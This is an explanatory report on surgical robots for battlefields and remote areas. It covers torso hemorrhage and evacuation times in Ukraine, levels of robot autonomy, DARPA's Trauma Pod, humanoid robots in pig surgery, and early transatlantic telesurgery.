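# Surgical robots for combat zones and isolated areas, and the human surgeon who supervises them

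## Why surgeons are out of reach, and how robots operate

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves surgical instruments inside a patient's body. In most robotic operations today, a surgeon sits at a console a few steps from the operating table and controls every movement. For about forty years, engineers and military doctors have also hoped to use these machines where there is no surgeon, such as near a front line, on a ship, or in a village a day's drive from the nearest hospital. A surgeon elsewhere could control the robot over a communications link, or the robot could do part or all of the operation itself.

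This hope predates the surgical robotics industry. SRI International's *Surgical Theater* recounts how the Californian research institute began developing remote surgery in the 1980s for battlefields, underserved rural regions and astronauts. The technology became the da Vinci Surgical System, now the best-known surgical robot, which hospitals bought for planned keyhole operations. It is used almost entirely in well-equipped hospitals, on patients whose condition is stable.

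### From the wound to the surgeon

Suppose a drone explodes near a soldier and a metal fragment enters his right side, just below the ribs, and tears the liver. The hole in the skin may be small and hardly bleed while blood collects inside the abdomen. *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (Willis, 2025), a briefing for the US military research agency DARPA, uses a liver wound as its example of an injury that is hard to reach, may not bleed outwardly and kills without surgery.

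If the fragment had hit his thigh, a comrade could have tightened a tourniquet above the wound, but a tourniquet can't be used on a liver. Doctors use the term non-compressible torso hemorrhage for bleeding inside the chest, abdomen or pelvis that no tourniquet or hand pressure can stop. Under the research definition in *The epidemiology of noncompressible torso hemorrhage* (Stannard, Morrison and colleagues, 2013), the patient had to have a chest injury, a severe tear of the liver, spleen or kidney, damage to a major vessel, or a broken pelvic ring. He also had to be in shock or need an urgent operation to stop the bleeding.

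NATO armies number their medical posts by what each can do. If the soldier's comrades can move him, he goes first to Role 1, the most forward post, where medics and sometimes a doctor work without a surgeon. They can give him blood or plasma, keep him warm, treat his pain and watch him. Role 2 is a small unit with a surgical team, Role 3 a larger field hospital with specialists, and Role 4 a full hospital far in the rear or at home. Ukraine uses the same four roles, as the defense ministry explained in ArmyInform's *How the Military Medical System saves lives in War* (2025). The soldier must therefore get from Role 1 to Role 2 before a surgeon can treat him.

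When he gets there, the surgeon will do damage control surgery, a short operation that only stops bleeding and contamination and leaves proper repair of the liver for later. She opens the abdomen with a long cut, presses gauze packs around the liver, ties off or burns closed the vessels she can find, closes any holes in the bowel and covers the abdomen temporarily. She has to hurry because a patient who has lost a lot of blood becomes cold and his blood turns acidic, and cold, acidic blood clots badly. A long operation makes all of this worse. Willis puts the time for damage control at under 30 minutes and the incision at 18 to 35 centimeters. Andrii Telezhnyi, who leads the surgeons of a Ukrainian medical battalion, told the Kyiv Independent that his team sometimes halts an operation midway, once it judges that the soldier can survive the trip to a city hospital (*In Ukraine's drone-dominated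 battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, 2026).

### Why time decides

An adult has about five liters of blood, and Willis counts the loss of 40 percent of it, two liters, as lethal. A large torn artery can lose that much in minutes, while a leak of 0.012 milliliters per second, less than a milliliter a minute, takes 48 hours. A man with a bleeding liver may therefore die before anyone reaches him, or he may talk to the medic for a day before he dies.

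Military planners have tried to design the chain of care around the faster cases. The usual standard is the 10-1-2 timeline, which *Drone-Induced Midfacial Blast Injuries* describes as bleeding control within 10 minutes, advanced resuscitation within one hour and damage control surgery within two.

Some of the better evidence on how long people with torso bleeding survive comes from civilians. *Survival Times for Truncal Hemorrhage Patients in a Prolonged Care Trauma System* (Mould-Millman, 2026) followed 2,685 adults with torso injuries in the Western Cape of South Africa, where violence is common and there is far too little capacity to treat the injured. Within 24 hours, 111 had died, half of them within three hours of injury. The 716 patients with severe hemorrhage accounted for 106 of the deaths. The chance of living to 24 hours rose with each hour survived until about 3.6 hours after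 injury, then barely changed. Battlefield figures would look worse, since the study left out people who were dead at the scene and included many with slight bleeding. It also did not report separately on patients who needed an operation and never got one, so it can't show how long an untreated liver wound takes to kill.

Still, the shape of the curve matters for robots. People who bleed fast die early, wherever the nearest Role 2 post is. Someone who is still alive after eight hours is probably bleeding slowly, or has stopped. A robot at Role 1 could help the people in between, who would survive the trip to Role 1 but bleed to death before reaching Role 2. Their number depends on how long each leg of the journey takes.

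### How many of the dead were survivable

The standard figures come from the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Death on the battlefield (2001-2011)*, Eastridge, Mabry and colleagues (2012) reviewed autopsy and other records of 4,596 US combat deaths between October 2001 and June 2011. Of these casualties, 87.3 percent died before reaching a military hospital. A panel of surgeons, pathologists and other specialists judged 976 of the deaths before hospital, about a quarter, to have been "potentially survivable." Bleeding accounted for 90.9 percent of the 976. In two thirds of the bleeding cases, roughly 600 people over almost ten years, the lethal site was the torso.

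The panel defined "potentially survivable" generously. It assumed that each casualty had immediate access to a US military hospital with advanced surgery, and it ignored the enemy, the weather, the terrain and the time that evacuation takes. It tended to count doubtful cases as survivable, though it excluded the worst liver wounds, in which the organ has torn away from its attachments. The figure of 600 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the lives that surgery at the front might have saved than to a forecast. The panel thought that no available treatment could have prevented three quarters of the deaths before hospital.

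The same paper reports that bleeding from the limbs killed 23.3 service members a year before the US military issued modern tourniquets widely, and 3.5 a year afterward. A cheap strap that any soldier can apply had prevented most of these deaths, but medics had nothing equivalent for bleeding from the torso.

A surgeon might have made the difference there. Stannard and colleagues found 331 cases of non-compressible torso hemorrhage among 15,209 battle injuries in the US trauma registry, and only 18.7 percent of those patients died when they had a functioning surgical system behind them. But the registry mostly records people who reached a hospital, so it misses many who bled to death sooner. *Died of wounds on the battlefield* covers 558 US casualties who died after reaching a hospital. Its panel rated 287 of those deaths potentially survivable, and bleeding was the main cause in 230 of them.

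### Evacuation times in Ukraine

American helicopters in Iraq and Afghanistan had little to fear from enemy aircraft, but in Ukraine neither side controls the air, and small drones watch the roads. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that vehicles often had to stop 10 to 20 kilometers from the most forward positions, so soldiers had to carry the wounded on foot in view of the drones. Ground robots that fetch casualties help, but a deputy battalion commander said they fail to reach the positions four times out of five.

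The published waiting times vary widely:

- Chevalley, Mattsson and Sandström (2026), in *Military medicine in transparent large-scale combat operations*, cite analyses of large wars that describe evacuation delays of 8 to 12 hours. They collected no times of their own.
- CEPA's *Combat Medicine*, from a Washington policy institute, has the wounded in Ukraine often lying on the battlefield for six, eight or 12 hours, or longer.
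- For Russian casualties, Rosa Hernandez and Mandell (2026), in *How Russia's War on Ukraine Changed Russian Military Medicine*, found an average of 14.5 hours between wounding and arrival at the first qualified surgical team. Their sources were Russian-language periodicals, mainly defense journals.
- Oleh Tokarchuk, a physician with a Ukrainian mountain assault brigade, put the average at one, two or even three days in ArmyInform's *We need armored evacuation* (2025).
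- The Kyiv Independent gives a range from hours to days, and sometimes more than a month.

*15-kilometer flight into kill zone* (Mukhina, 2026) reported an extreme case in November, in which a soldier who had lost a foot waited 57 days near the Russian border until a drone flew him out.

The figures vary partly because they measure different intervals. The Russian average covers the time until a casualty reaches the first surgical team, while several of the Ukrainian figures cover only the time until someone can move the casualty. Brigades also differ, and a doctor's spoken estimate is less reliable than a measurement. Registry data suggest that the very long waits, though real, are not typical of the people who reach care. *Electronic Medical Systems as Platforms for Trauma Registry-based Knowledge Acquisition* (Batchinsky, 2026) gives times for 116 tourniquets on patients in Ukraine. Half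 had come off or been replaced within about three hours, a quarter took more than 17.5 hours, and 14 took more than a day. But soldiers who died waiting rarely appear in any such records, as Rosa Hernandez and Mandell say of their Russian sources. There seems to be no better estimate of these deaths than that of one Ukrainian medic, who told the Kyiv Independent that, in his experience, 80 percent of those whom a timely evacuation might have saved died at the front.

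The usefulness of a surgical robot depends as much on where casualties wait as on how long they wait. Much of the wait now comes before the casualty reaches any medical post. Casualty collection points are usually at least 10 kilometers behind the front, according to another medic in the same article. A robot at Role 1 would not help a man who can't leave his trench, but it would help with the later leg from Role 1 to a surgeon, which has also grown longer as surgical units have moved back or underground.

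Chevalley and colleagues warn that moving responsibility for treatment forward without matching training, blood, oxygen and communications only shifts risk onto less supported personnel. They add that a protected facility may serve better than an exposed one, even if reaching it takes longer than the ideal time limit. Anyone who wants to place a large, power-hungry machine in a forward post has to address both concerns. More conventional measures can also give the wounded more time to reach surgery. Holcomb, Rauch and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing a US-Ukraine Partnership for Trauma Care and Education*, report from meetings of American, NATO and Ukrainian clinicians that survival improved where units made early transfusion routine, and that preventable deaths rose where scarcity or the need for authorization delayed it.

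### Isolated areas in peacetime

Far more people lack a surgeon in peacetime than in any war. The estimate most writers use comes from the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery, an international group of researchers and clinicians, which reported in 2015 that about five billion people could not get safe, affordable surgical and anesthesia care when they needed it, and that the world needed about 143 million more operations each year. The estimate is old, and it reflects more than distance. People counted as having access only if they could reach a suitable hospital within two hours, find staff and equipment there, have a safe operation and pay for it without financial ruin. Many of the five billion live near a hospital that fails one of the other conditions.

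Staff shortages are a major reason surgeons are out of reach. Hampus Holmer and colleagues counted the world's surgeons, anesthesiologists and obstetricians in the same year and found that low-income and lower-middle-income countries had 48 percent of the world's population but only about a fifth of these specialists. The problem is milder in rich countries, but small hospitals there often lack particular specialists. Duke Today's *Bringing Specialized Surgery to Rural Communities Through Robotics* (2026) describes rural American patients who travel long distances to major medical centers and are treated later as a result.

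A robot fits some of these gaps better than others. If a rural hospital has an operating room, an anesthesiologist, blood and nurses but no surgeon for a particular operation, a distant surgeon could perform it through a robot. A hospital that also lacks the room, staff and blood would need those too, and buying a robot would leave less money for them.

### How a surgical robot works

Most robots that operate on soft tissue follow the design of the da Vinci, which US regulators first approved for keyhole surgery in 2000. It has two main parts, one for the surgeon and one for the patient, with a computer between them.

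The surgeon works at a console, holding two handles and looking into a viewer that shows a magnified, three-dimensional picture from inside the body. A stand beside the patient has several mechanical arms. One arm carries the camera, and the others carry thin instruments such as graspers, scissors, needle holders and tools that seal blood vessels with heat. Many of these instruments bend at the tip like a wrist, which ordinary keyhole instruments can't do.

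Before the robot is used, people at the operating table put the patient to sleep, make cuts of a few centimeters or less, push hollow tubes through them and usually inflate the abdomen with gas to make room. They then attach the robot's arms and slide the instruments in through the tubes. As the surgeon operates, the computer reads the position of the surgeon's hands many times a second, calculates how each joint of each arm must move to bring the instrument tip to the matching position, and drives the motors. It can filter out hand tremor and scale large movements down to small ones. This is called teleoperation, meaning that a person moves the instruments in real time without the robot making any decisions.

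Even when the surgeon operates from a console, a surgical robot needs a team beside the patient. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, describe bedside assistants who hold tissue aside, apply staples, rinse the wound and suck out fluid, all by hand. They also note that an operation with the da Vinci uses more skilled staff than the same keyhole operation without it. Someone also has to change instruments, give anesthesia and, if a vessel tears, pull the robot away and open the patient. Forward posts and remote clinics are short of people who can do this work.

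The soldier with the torn liver is a poor match for this machine in other ways too. According to Willis, robotic surgery in hospitals involves several outpatient visits beforehand, laboratory tests, scans, a patient with a stable blood volume and up to five hours of operating. A damage control surgeon has no plan and a patient who is losing blood. Blood also covers the camera's view, whereas a surgeon working through a long open cut can at least feel for the source of a bleed she can't see. Ukrainian surgeons do use keyhole methods on wounded patients whose blood pressure is steady. Holcomb and colleagues report these methods in 8 to 25 percent of cases at Role 3 hospitals.

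### Six levels of autonomy

Teleoperation is the lowest level on a scale of robot autonomy. Most researchers now use the version that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in *Science Robotics* in 2017, which has six levels, from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's hands | Makes every decision and movement | A surgeon removes a gallbladder with a da Vinci |
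| 1. Robot assistance | Steadies or limits the surgeon's movements | Steers throughout | The MAKO arm stops a bone cutter at the edge of the planned area |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out one step on command | Chooses the step, marks the place and starts it | A robot sews along a line that the surgeon has drawn |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan and carries it out | Approves or changes the plan, then watches | ROBODOC plans from a CT scan and mills a cavity in bone for a knee implant |
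| 4. High autonomy | Makes the decisions during an operation and acts on them | Watches, and can stop it or take over | A robot removes a gallbladder and chooses each next step itself |
| 5. Full autonomy | Decides whether and how to treat, and does so | Nothing | A robot finds and stops a liver bleed with only a medic present, the goal of DARPA's MASH program |

The boundaries between levels are not sharp. One could put the da Vinci at Level 1 because its tremor filtering gives the surgeon a little assistance, and ROBODOC could reasonably go at Level 2 or 3. Yip and Das avoid some of this ambiguity with four broader categories: direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Their supervised autonomy category covers roughly Levels 2 to 4, with the robot carrying out a step itself while a surgeon approves the plan, watches and can intervene.

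A robot with a high level of autonomy isn't necessarily doing a hard operation. ROBODOC could work by itself early on because bone is stiff, so a plan that its software makes from a scan, and that the surgeon checks, still fits the bone when the cutting starts. The CyberKnife, which Yip and Das also class as supervised, aims beams of radiation at a tumor and corrects for the patient's breathing, but it never has to touch the tissue. Operating on a liver poses problems that ROBODOC has done very little to solve. The liver is soft, moves with each breath, changes shape under an instrument and, in a wounded soldier, lies in a pool of blood.

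### Where the surgeon is, and who decides

Remote surgery and autonomous surgery are different, though people often treat them as the same, perhaps because in both cases nobody stands over the patient with a scalpel. The scale above measures how much the robot decides, not how far away the surgeon is. At every level except 5, she could be in the same room or on another continent.

Telesurgery is teleoperation with the surgeon and patient at different sites. If a surgeon in a rear hospital operated on the soldier's liver this way, she would find the bleed, choose what to do and make each movement, so the robot at his side would be at Level 0 no matter how far away she was. This keeps a skilled human in charge of everything, but it takes her full attention and needs a fast, steady link throughout the operation, in a war where both sides jam radio signals.

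Under supervised autonomy, the robot would place the clip or seal the vessel itself once the surgeon had approved the plan. In principle, the link then carries less data, because she sends approvals and perhaps a command to stop instead of continuous hand movements. But if she must also take over when the robot fails, she needs a connection good enough for telesurgery at that moment, which may well be the worst moment of the operation. A surgeon in the room could take over without the link, but a post that has its own surgeon needs the robot much less.

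A fully autonomous robot needs neither the link nor the surgeon. It would have to recognize that the soldier was bleeding, find the liver wound, decide to treat it, and stop the bleeding. If it misidentified the source of the bleeding, only the medics at Role 1 would be there to notice, and they are not trained to finish the operation.

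## Robots in place of the bedside team: the Trauma Pod and humanoids

The engineers who first designed surgical robots for the battlefield were trying to replace little more than the surgeon's presence at the operating table. At SRI in the late 1980s, a group under Philip Green built a console from which a surgeon could control instruments remotely while watching a three-dimensional image of the wound. SRI calls this the world's first telepresence surgery technology. Telepresence means that the surgeon sees and moves as if she were standing at the table. Richard Satava, an army surgeon, took the idea to DARPA in the early 1990s. The plan was for an armored vehicle to carry the robot's arms close to the fighting while the surgeon stayed at a field hospital in the rear.

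Intuitive Surgical, founded in 1995, licensed SRI's technology and turned it into the da Vinci. Designing for hospitals made the problem much easier, because a hospital already has an anesthesiologist, nurses, sterile instruments, steady power and someone who can open the patient if the machine fails. An armored vehicle would have to carry all of these.

DARPA returned to battlefield surgical robots in the 2000s and chose SRI to lead the Trauma Pod project. This time the engineers also wanted to replace the bedside team, leaving the patient as the only human in the operating room.

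### The Trauma Pod

Pablo Garcia and colleagues described the first phase in *Trauma Pod* (2009). A surgeon outside the room teleoperated a da Vinci, so the surgery itself was at Level 0. Other machines around the robot did the work of two nurses. In an ordinary operating room, a scrub nurse stands at the table in sterile clothing and hands over instruments, while a circulating nurse fetches supplies from outside the sterile area. Together they count everything that goes into the patient so that nothing is left there by mistake.

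If the surgeon wanted scissors instead of a grasper, she asked for them aloud. A robot arm took the grasper off the da Vinci, attached the scissors and put the grasper back in a rack. When she needed supplies, the arm fetched them from a dispenser and held them where the da Vinci's instruments could pick them up. Software tracked and counted the supplies and kept a record of the procedure. An X-ray machine in the room could produce a three-dimensional scan or show a live flat image during the operation.

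Automation was easier because none of the automated tasks involved living tissue. Scissors, for example, are rigid and always hang in the same slot of a rack, so an arm can follow a path an engineer planned in advance. The surgeon read the scans, decided what to do and did all the work on tissue, including every stitch.

The team tried the system on a phantom. According to SRI, the surgeon used simulated CT images to find the injury, sewed up a section of artificial bowel, and placed a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged vessel, in the groin. Both procedures are used in damage control surgery. Garcia and colleagues found that the machines changed tools and delivered supplies at least as fast as nurses do.

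There is much less information about errors. SRI says the surgeon performed critical tasks "with 100% accuracy," but gives neither the number of attempts nor a definition of an error. Even 100 consecutive, faultless tool changes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, and a long operation can involve dozens of changes. With no staff in the room, a dropped instrument or a jammed rack could stop the surgery.

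No army has fielded a Trauma Pod. SRI mentions further work with DARPA and the US Army on later versions but doesn't explain why none reached soldiers. The design suggests some reasons. A phantom needs no anesthetic, doesn't go into shock and doesn't fill the camera's view with blood, so the demonstration left out most of what makes the soldier with the torn liver hard to save. The engineers had also automated the jobs that a forward post could most easily give to a medic, such as handing over instruments. Anesthesia is harder to staff, because a medic can't learn in a few weeks to anesthetize a man who has lost two liters of blood. Replacing two nurses with machines would have had the real advantage of putting fewer people in range of enemy fire, but the army would have had to move, power and repair a lot of equipment near the front, including a da Vinci, extra robot arms, a dispenser and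 an X-ray machine.

### A humanoid with hand-held instruments

Engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego are trying a robot shaped like a person instead of building a special machine for each job. In principle, it can stand where people stand and use the tools they use. Michael Yip, who leads the engineering side, argues in UC San Diego's *the robot will see you now* that nobody can justify buying a special-purpose robot for every new task. He doesn't expect humanoids to relieve the shortage of medical staff in the near future.

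*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) reports the first operations on live animals with a humanoid robot. The team used the G1, a general-purpose humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree that is five feet tall and weighs 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 pounds for a specialized surgical robot. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* gives the G1's price as about $13,500, or more than $67,000 with dexterous hands, while a da Vinci costs from half a million dollars to several million.

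A surgeon controlled the humanoid, which made no decisions of its own. She wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional view from inside the body, and she moved two handles to control the robot's hands. The handles came from the research version of the da Vinci, so the robot's low price doesn't cover the whole system.

The difficult part was moving the instruments safely through the abdominal wall. A keyhole instrument has to pivot at the hole like an oar in an oarlock, or it drags on skin and muscle. The da Vinci's arms have a mechanism that keeps this pivot point still. The G1 has no such mechanism, so its software has to calculate the pivot. The team attached boards with printed markers at the holes, and the camera in the robot's head located them. The software then worked out where the wrist had to go to put the instrument's tip in the right place.

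The instruments were also made for human hands. When a person bends the handle, a linkage bends the tip by twice the angle. The engineers built a mount to hold the handle and added a small motor to open and close the jaws. They had to measure the instruments themselves because the manufacturer doesn't publish the dimensions. Small errors in these measurements, or in the estimated position of the hole where the instrument enters the body, grow along the shaft. With half the instrument inside, a one-millimeter error in the hole's position can become two millimeters at the tip.

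### Bench tests and practice drills

In bench tests, the robot's hand followed the surgeon's about 156 milliseconds late, slightly more than the 150 milliseconds that Liang and colleagues cite as the usual limit for a surgical robot. This measurement leaves out the time the camera picture takes to reach the surgeon, so the round-trip delay must have been longer.

Accuracy depended heavily on the movement. When the software commanded a straight line of 100 millimeters, the tip strayed from the best-fitting line by an average of 1.3 millimeters, close to the roughly one millimeter that surgical robots achieve. When it commanded a circle 80 millimeters across, the tip was off by 10.4 millimeters, about a quarter of the radius. In an operation the surgeon sees the tip going astray and corrects it, so these figures overstate the error that would reach the tissue, but they do show how much she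 has to correct.

The team then compared the humanoid with a da Vinci and with the same kind of bendable instruments used by hand. In the first drill, 12 novices and six surgeons moved rubber rings between pegs. In the second drill, 13 people with surgical training moved six small objects across a board and back, a standard exercise for keyhole surgeons.

| Average result | By hand | Humanoid | da Vinci |
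|---|---|---|---|
| Rings: time per trial | 64 seconds | 75 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Rings: error points (lower is better) | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Pegs: time | 878 seconds | 560 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Pegs: combined score out of 100 | 70 | 85 | 98 |

In the ring task, the humanoid matched the older research version of the da Vinci on errors. In the harder drill, it took almost five times as long as the current da Vinci Xi and scored lower. The five senior surgeons needed 273 seconds with the humanoid and 78 with the Xi, and they rated the humanoid more mentally demanding.

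The humanoid's lead over hand-held instruments means less than it seems. *LapSurgie*, an earlier paper from the same group (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), calls these bendable instruments very difficult to use without extensive training, and the participants had about five minutes to practice. The peg exercise normally has a limit of 300 seconds, so an average of 878 seconds by hand suggests that people were struggling with unfamiliar tools. A surgeon using the simpler straight instruments she knows would have been a better comparison. The 2025 paper's results for novices are identical to those in *Nature*, so they don't count as a second confirmation.

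Shanglei Liu, a surgeon on the team, says in UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* that operating with the humanoid is just as precise as operating with a surgical robot. The results of the ring drill give that claim some support, but those of the circles and the peg drill don't.

### Two operations on pigs

The surgeons removed the gallbladders of two anesthetized pigs. In this operation, the surgeon lifts the gallbladder, clears away tissue until she has a good view of the duct and artery that lead into it, closes both with clips, cuts them and peels the gallbladder off the liver. It is one of the most common keyhole operations, and its small working area suits a robot with short arms.

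People did a good deal of work before the robot moved. A veterinarian anesthetized the animal and monitored it throughout. Staff of the university's surgical training center cleaned and draped the skin. Surgeons made the cuts and placed four tubes. Engineers and surgeons then moved the humanoid to the table and adjusted its position until its hands could reach. It wore a harness as a precaution, though according to the paper it could have worked without one.

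One senior surgeon controlled the robot in both operations. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) calls the surgeon remote, but according to The Next Web the console stood beside the operating table. The experiment therefore didn't test operating at a distance, and help was close by if something went wrong.

Another surgeon, or a trainee with keyhole experience, worked at the table, moving and cleaning the camera, holding tissue aside and adjusting the instruments. The robot had no instrument that could apply clips, so the team moved one of its arms out of the way and closed the duct and artery by hand with ordinary keyhole tools. A mistake at this step can injure the bile duct or start serious bleeding.

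According to the paper, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and some tissue during the first operation, and a human gave most of the bedside help in both operations. The university's announcement and several news reports say instead that two humanoids working side by side did the second operation.

The surgeon's active time at the console was 56 minutes in the first operation and 32 in the second. (The steps listed for the second add up to 35 minutes, perhaps because the total leaves out the clipping by hand.) The second may have been faster because of practice, better preparation or an easier animal, but two operations are too few to tell. Console time also leaves out the interruptions when people had to position or recalibrate the robot, which happened eight times in the first operation and four in the second. This was partly because the robot drifted slightly at its base and the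 animal's breathing moved the holes. Staff who took part also reported intermittent overheating. The university says the operations took much longer than they would have with a specialized robot.

The team removed both gallbladders. In the second operation, some bile spilled and the liver bled a little, and the team controlled both with suction and heat. The surgeons had agreed beforehand to abandon the robot if the animal became unstable, if they couldn't see or reach well enough to continue safely, or if the machine failed, but they never had to. Afterward, four members of the surgical team rated the system's readiness for clinical use at an average of 2.5 out of 5.

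Liu told Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, that using the humanoid felt like the early days of robotic surgery, with colliding instruments, delay and "a need for constant repositioning." He expects rapid improvement, noting that the project went from an idea to live surgery in nine months, whereas the first surgical robots took decades. That seems plausible for calibration, delay and clumsy movement. A larger humanoid, better measurements of the instruments and faster software could each remove some of these problems, but surgery would still need an anesthesiologist.

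### A humanoid as the assistant

A humanoid might be more useful assisting a surgeon than replacing her. Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tried the same model of robot as an assistant in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*. The robot held the camera while an experienced surgeon operated on the sinuses of a cadaver, and a researcher moved its arm using a headset and hand controllers. The team tied the robot to a chair, so it did not use its legs.

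The camera stayed steady and the surgeon finished the procedure. He called the robot's work "better than what I expected, but nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant's. The robot took up the middle of the narrow passage, where he wanted to put his own instruments. He could also see on the camera image that it pressed too hard on the surrounding tissue, which would have been risky in a living patient. The researcher could feel nothing through the controls. Cho and colleagues don't know whether the robot, the controls or the researcher's inexperience caused these problems.

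The surgeon cared most about what happens when the robot fails. He wanted it to warn him beforehand and withdraw smoothly from the patient, though he couldn't continue operating without the camera. He thought it would be fairly easy to teach a robot to steer the camera by itself, and he liked the idea of a robot that hands over instruments. The Trauma Pod's arm already did that in the 2000s with a fixed rack, so the job doesn't require a humanoid.

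This experiment didn't reduce the number of people needed, because one person controlled the robot that held the camera, and one person usually holds it by hand. A teleoperated assistant would help a remote clinic only if its operator could be somewhere else, and the clinic would then need a reliable link for the assistant as well as for the surgeon.

### What a village, a ship or a forward post would still need

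Liu says the humanoid is easy to deploy "anywhere from rural areas, to the battlefield, and even to space." Yip adds remote communities and disaster sites. The humanoids' strongest advantage is their size. Two people could carry a 60-pound robot into a tent or a ship's sick bay, while an 1,800-pound surgical robot might not fit through the door. In telesurgery the console would stay with the surgeon, so the remote site wouldn't need room for it. The site would still need a camera system, a gas supply to inflate the abdomen, suction, a table, lights and everything needed for anesthesia.

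The G1's small size also causes some of the trouble. Its arm span is 450 millimeters, according to the paper, against 1.6 to 1.8 meters for an adult, and the surgeons blamed its limited reach and strength for much of the repositioning. Removing a gallbladder keeps the instruments in one corner of the abdomen, but a damage control surgeon may have to search the whole abdomen and pull a heavy liver aside. Nobody has tried that with a humanoid. Keyhole surgery would avoid a long cut, but the gas that inflates the abdomen slows the return of blood to the heart, which a bleeding patient tolerates badly.

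On a ship, a standing robot would have to shift its weight to keep its balance as the deck rolled, and its hands would tend to shift too while they held instruments inside a patient. The crew could strap it down, as the Johns Hopkins team did, but it would then lose much of the benefit of legs. It could still walk to the table, fetch things and clean up afterward. Yip's group wants humanoids to do these jobs, but the robots didn't do them in these experiments.

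The following table sets the jobs of a bedside team against what robots did in the studies above.

| Job | What a robot did | Who did it for the pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Give anesthesia and support breathing | Squeezed a ventilation bag on a mannequin, under human control | A veterinarian |
| Clean and drape the patient | Nothing | Training center staff |
| Make the cuts and insert the tubes | Nothing | Surgeons |
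| Hold the camera | Held it throughout a cadaver operation and briefly for a pig, under human control | Mostly the assistant |
| Change instruments | Did so automatically for a phantom, in the Trauma Pod | People at the table |
| Close the duct and artery with clips | Nothing | Surgeons, by hand |
| Open the patient if the robot fails | Nothing | Surgeons were ready but didn't need to |

Anesthesia is the largest gap. In the mannequin experiments that Cho and colleagues mention, an operator also used a humanoid to listen with a stethoscope and guide procedures with ultrasound. Squeezing a bag to ventilate the patient is a small part of an anesthetist's work. An anesthetist must also put a breathing tube into the windpipe, choose drugs that won't stop a weakened heart, transfuse blood and notice changes within a minute or so. At Role 1 there may be a doctor who can do some of this. If there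 isn't, the soldier with the torn liver can't have the operation, even with a good surgical robot.

Sterility is a more ordinary problem than software, but it may take longer to solve. The San Diego team pulled gloves over the robot's arms, which Liang and colleagues say falls short of the standard for human patients. They also say that no commercial humanoid has parts that can go into an autoclave, the steam chamber hospitals use to sterilize instruments. Sterile covers might work, but they can block the robot's sensors and upset its calibration. They would probably also trap heat, and this robot already overheats. A machine with dozens of joints would also be hard to clean between patients in a dusty tent.

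A robot also needs electricity, from a battery or a cable, and so does the equipment around it. Power was a concern in xTechHumanoid, a US Army contest for military humanoids that ended in September 2026 and in which nine companies demonstrated their technology. Two of the five winners had built power systems and a third had built touch sensors for robot fingertips, the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026). The organizers plan to work next on the power and energy limits that could keep humanoids from being used in the field, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026). The contest wasn't about surgery, but losing power is a more serious problem for a robot holding a clamp inside a patient than for one carrying ammunition, which can simply stop.

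The low price helps most with repair. For the price of the cheapest da Vinci, a hospital could buy about seven humanoids with dexterous hands and keep some as spares. But a spare still has to be positioned and calibrated, and in San Diego the engineers who built the system were in the room to help. A village nurse or a medic would need a machine that calibrates itself, or at least one an engineer can fix over the link.

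The claim is strongest for a rural hospital that lacks only a surgeon. A cheap, portable humanoid could replace an expensive, heavy robot there once it is safe enough for patients. The hospital would still need someone who could open the abdomen if the robot or the link failed. The American College of Surgeons says clinical use is still years away. A Role 1 facility has no operating room and few of the staff a rural hospital has, so the humanoid would remove one of several obstacles.

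### A robot small enough to put inside the patient

A third approach is to shrink the surgical robot. MIRA, which Virtual Incision developed from research at the University of Nebraska, weighs about two pounds. It has two small arms and a camera, and most of the working part goes into the abdomen through a single cut. The surgeon teleoperates it from a console. In February 2024, US regulators authorized it for removing part of the colon in adults, so unlike the humanoid, it has met the sterility and safety requirements for at least one operation.

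That same month, surgeons in Lincoln, Nebraska, took turns controlling a version of MIRA aboard the International Space Station. They cut rubber bands that stood in for tissue, with a delay of more than half a second. The robot was in a closed box and there was no patient, so the test showed only that the machine could survive a launch and that surgeons could make simple cuts despite the delay. MIRA solves the weight problem better than either of the other designs. On a ship or in a forward post, however, someone would still have to anesthetize the patient, make the incision, insert MIRA and stop the bleeding by hand if the robot failed.

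## Operating on patients from another city or continent

The surgeon who used a humanoid robot to remove two pigs' gallbladders in 2026 sat beside the operating table. In 2001, surgeons had already removed a woman's gallbladder from across the Atlantic, using a more conventional robot. Since then, doctors have performed hundreds of remote operations, some from more than 10,000 kilometers away. The long-distance link has caused fewer problems than skeptics expected, but another surgeon has nearly always been next to the patient.

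### From New York to Strasbourg

On September 7, 2001, Jacques Marescaux and two other surgeons sat at a console in a Manhattan office building and operated on a 68-year-old woman with gallstones, who was in an operating room in Strasbourg. They had planned to work from a major American hospital, but few hospitals had the connection they needed, so they used a telecommunications company's offices. They operated with the Zeus robot, then a competitor of the da Vinci.

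Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues (2002), in *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery*, measured a delay of 155 milliseconds over a dedicated fiber-optic line, with an identical line in reserve. The surgeons in New York freed the gallbladder, its duct and its artery from the surrounding tissue. The operation took 54 minutes, including about ten spent changing instruments. There were no complications, and the patient went home after two days.

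A second team in Strasbourg did everything else. They inflated the abdomen, inserted the tubes, set up the robot's arms and held tissue aside. They also clipped the duct and artery, as the surgeons in San Diego had done for the pigs, took out the gallbladder and closed the cuts. According to CancerNetwork, two surgeons beside the patient were ready to stop the robot if something went wrong. They would presumably also have opened the abdomen if necessary.

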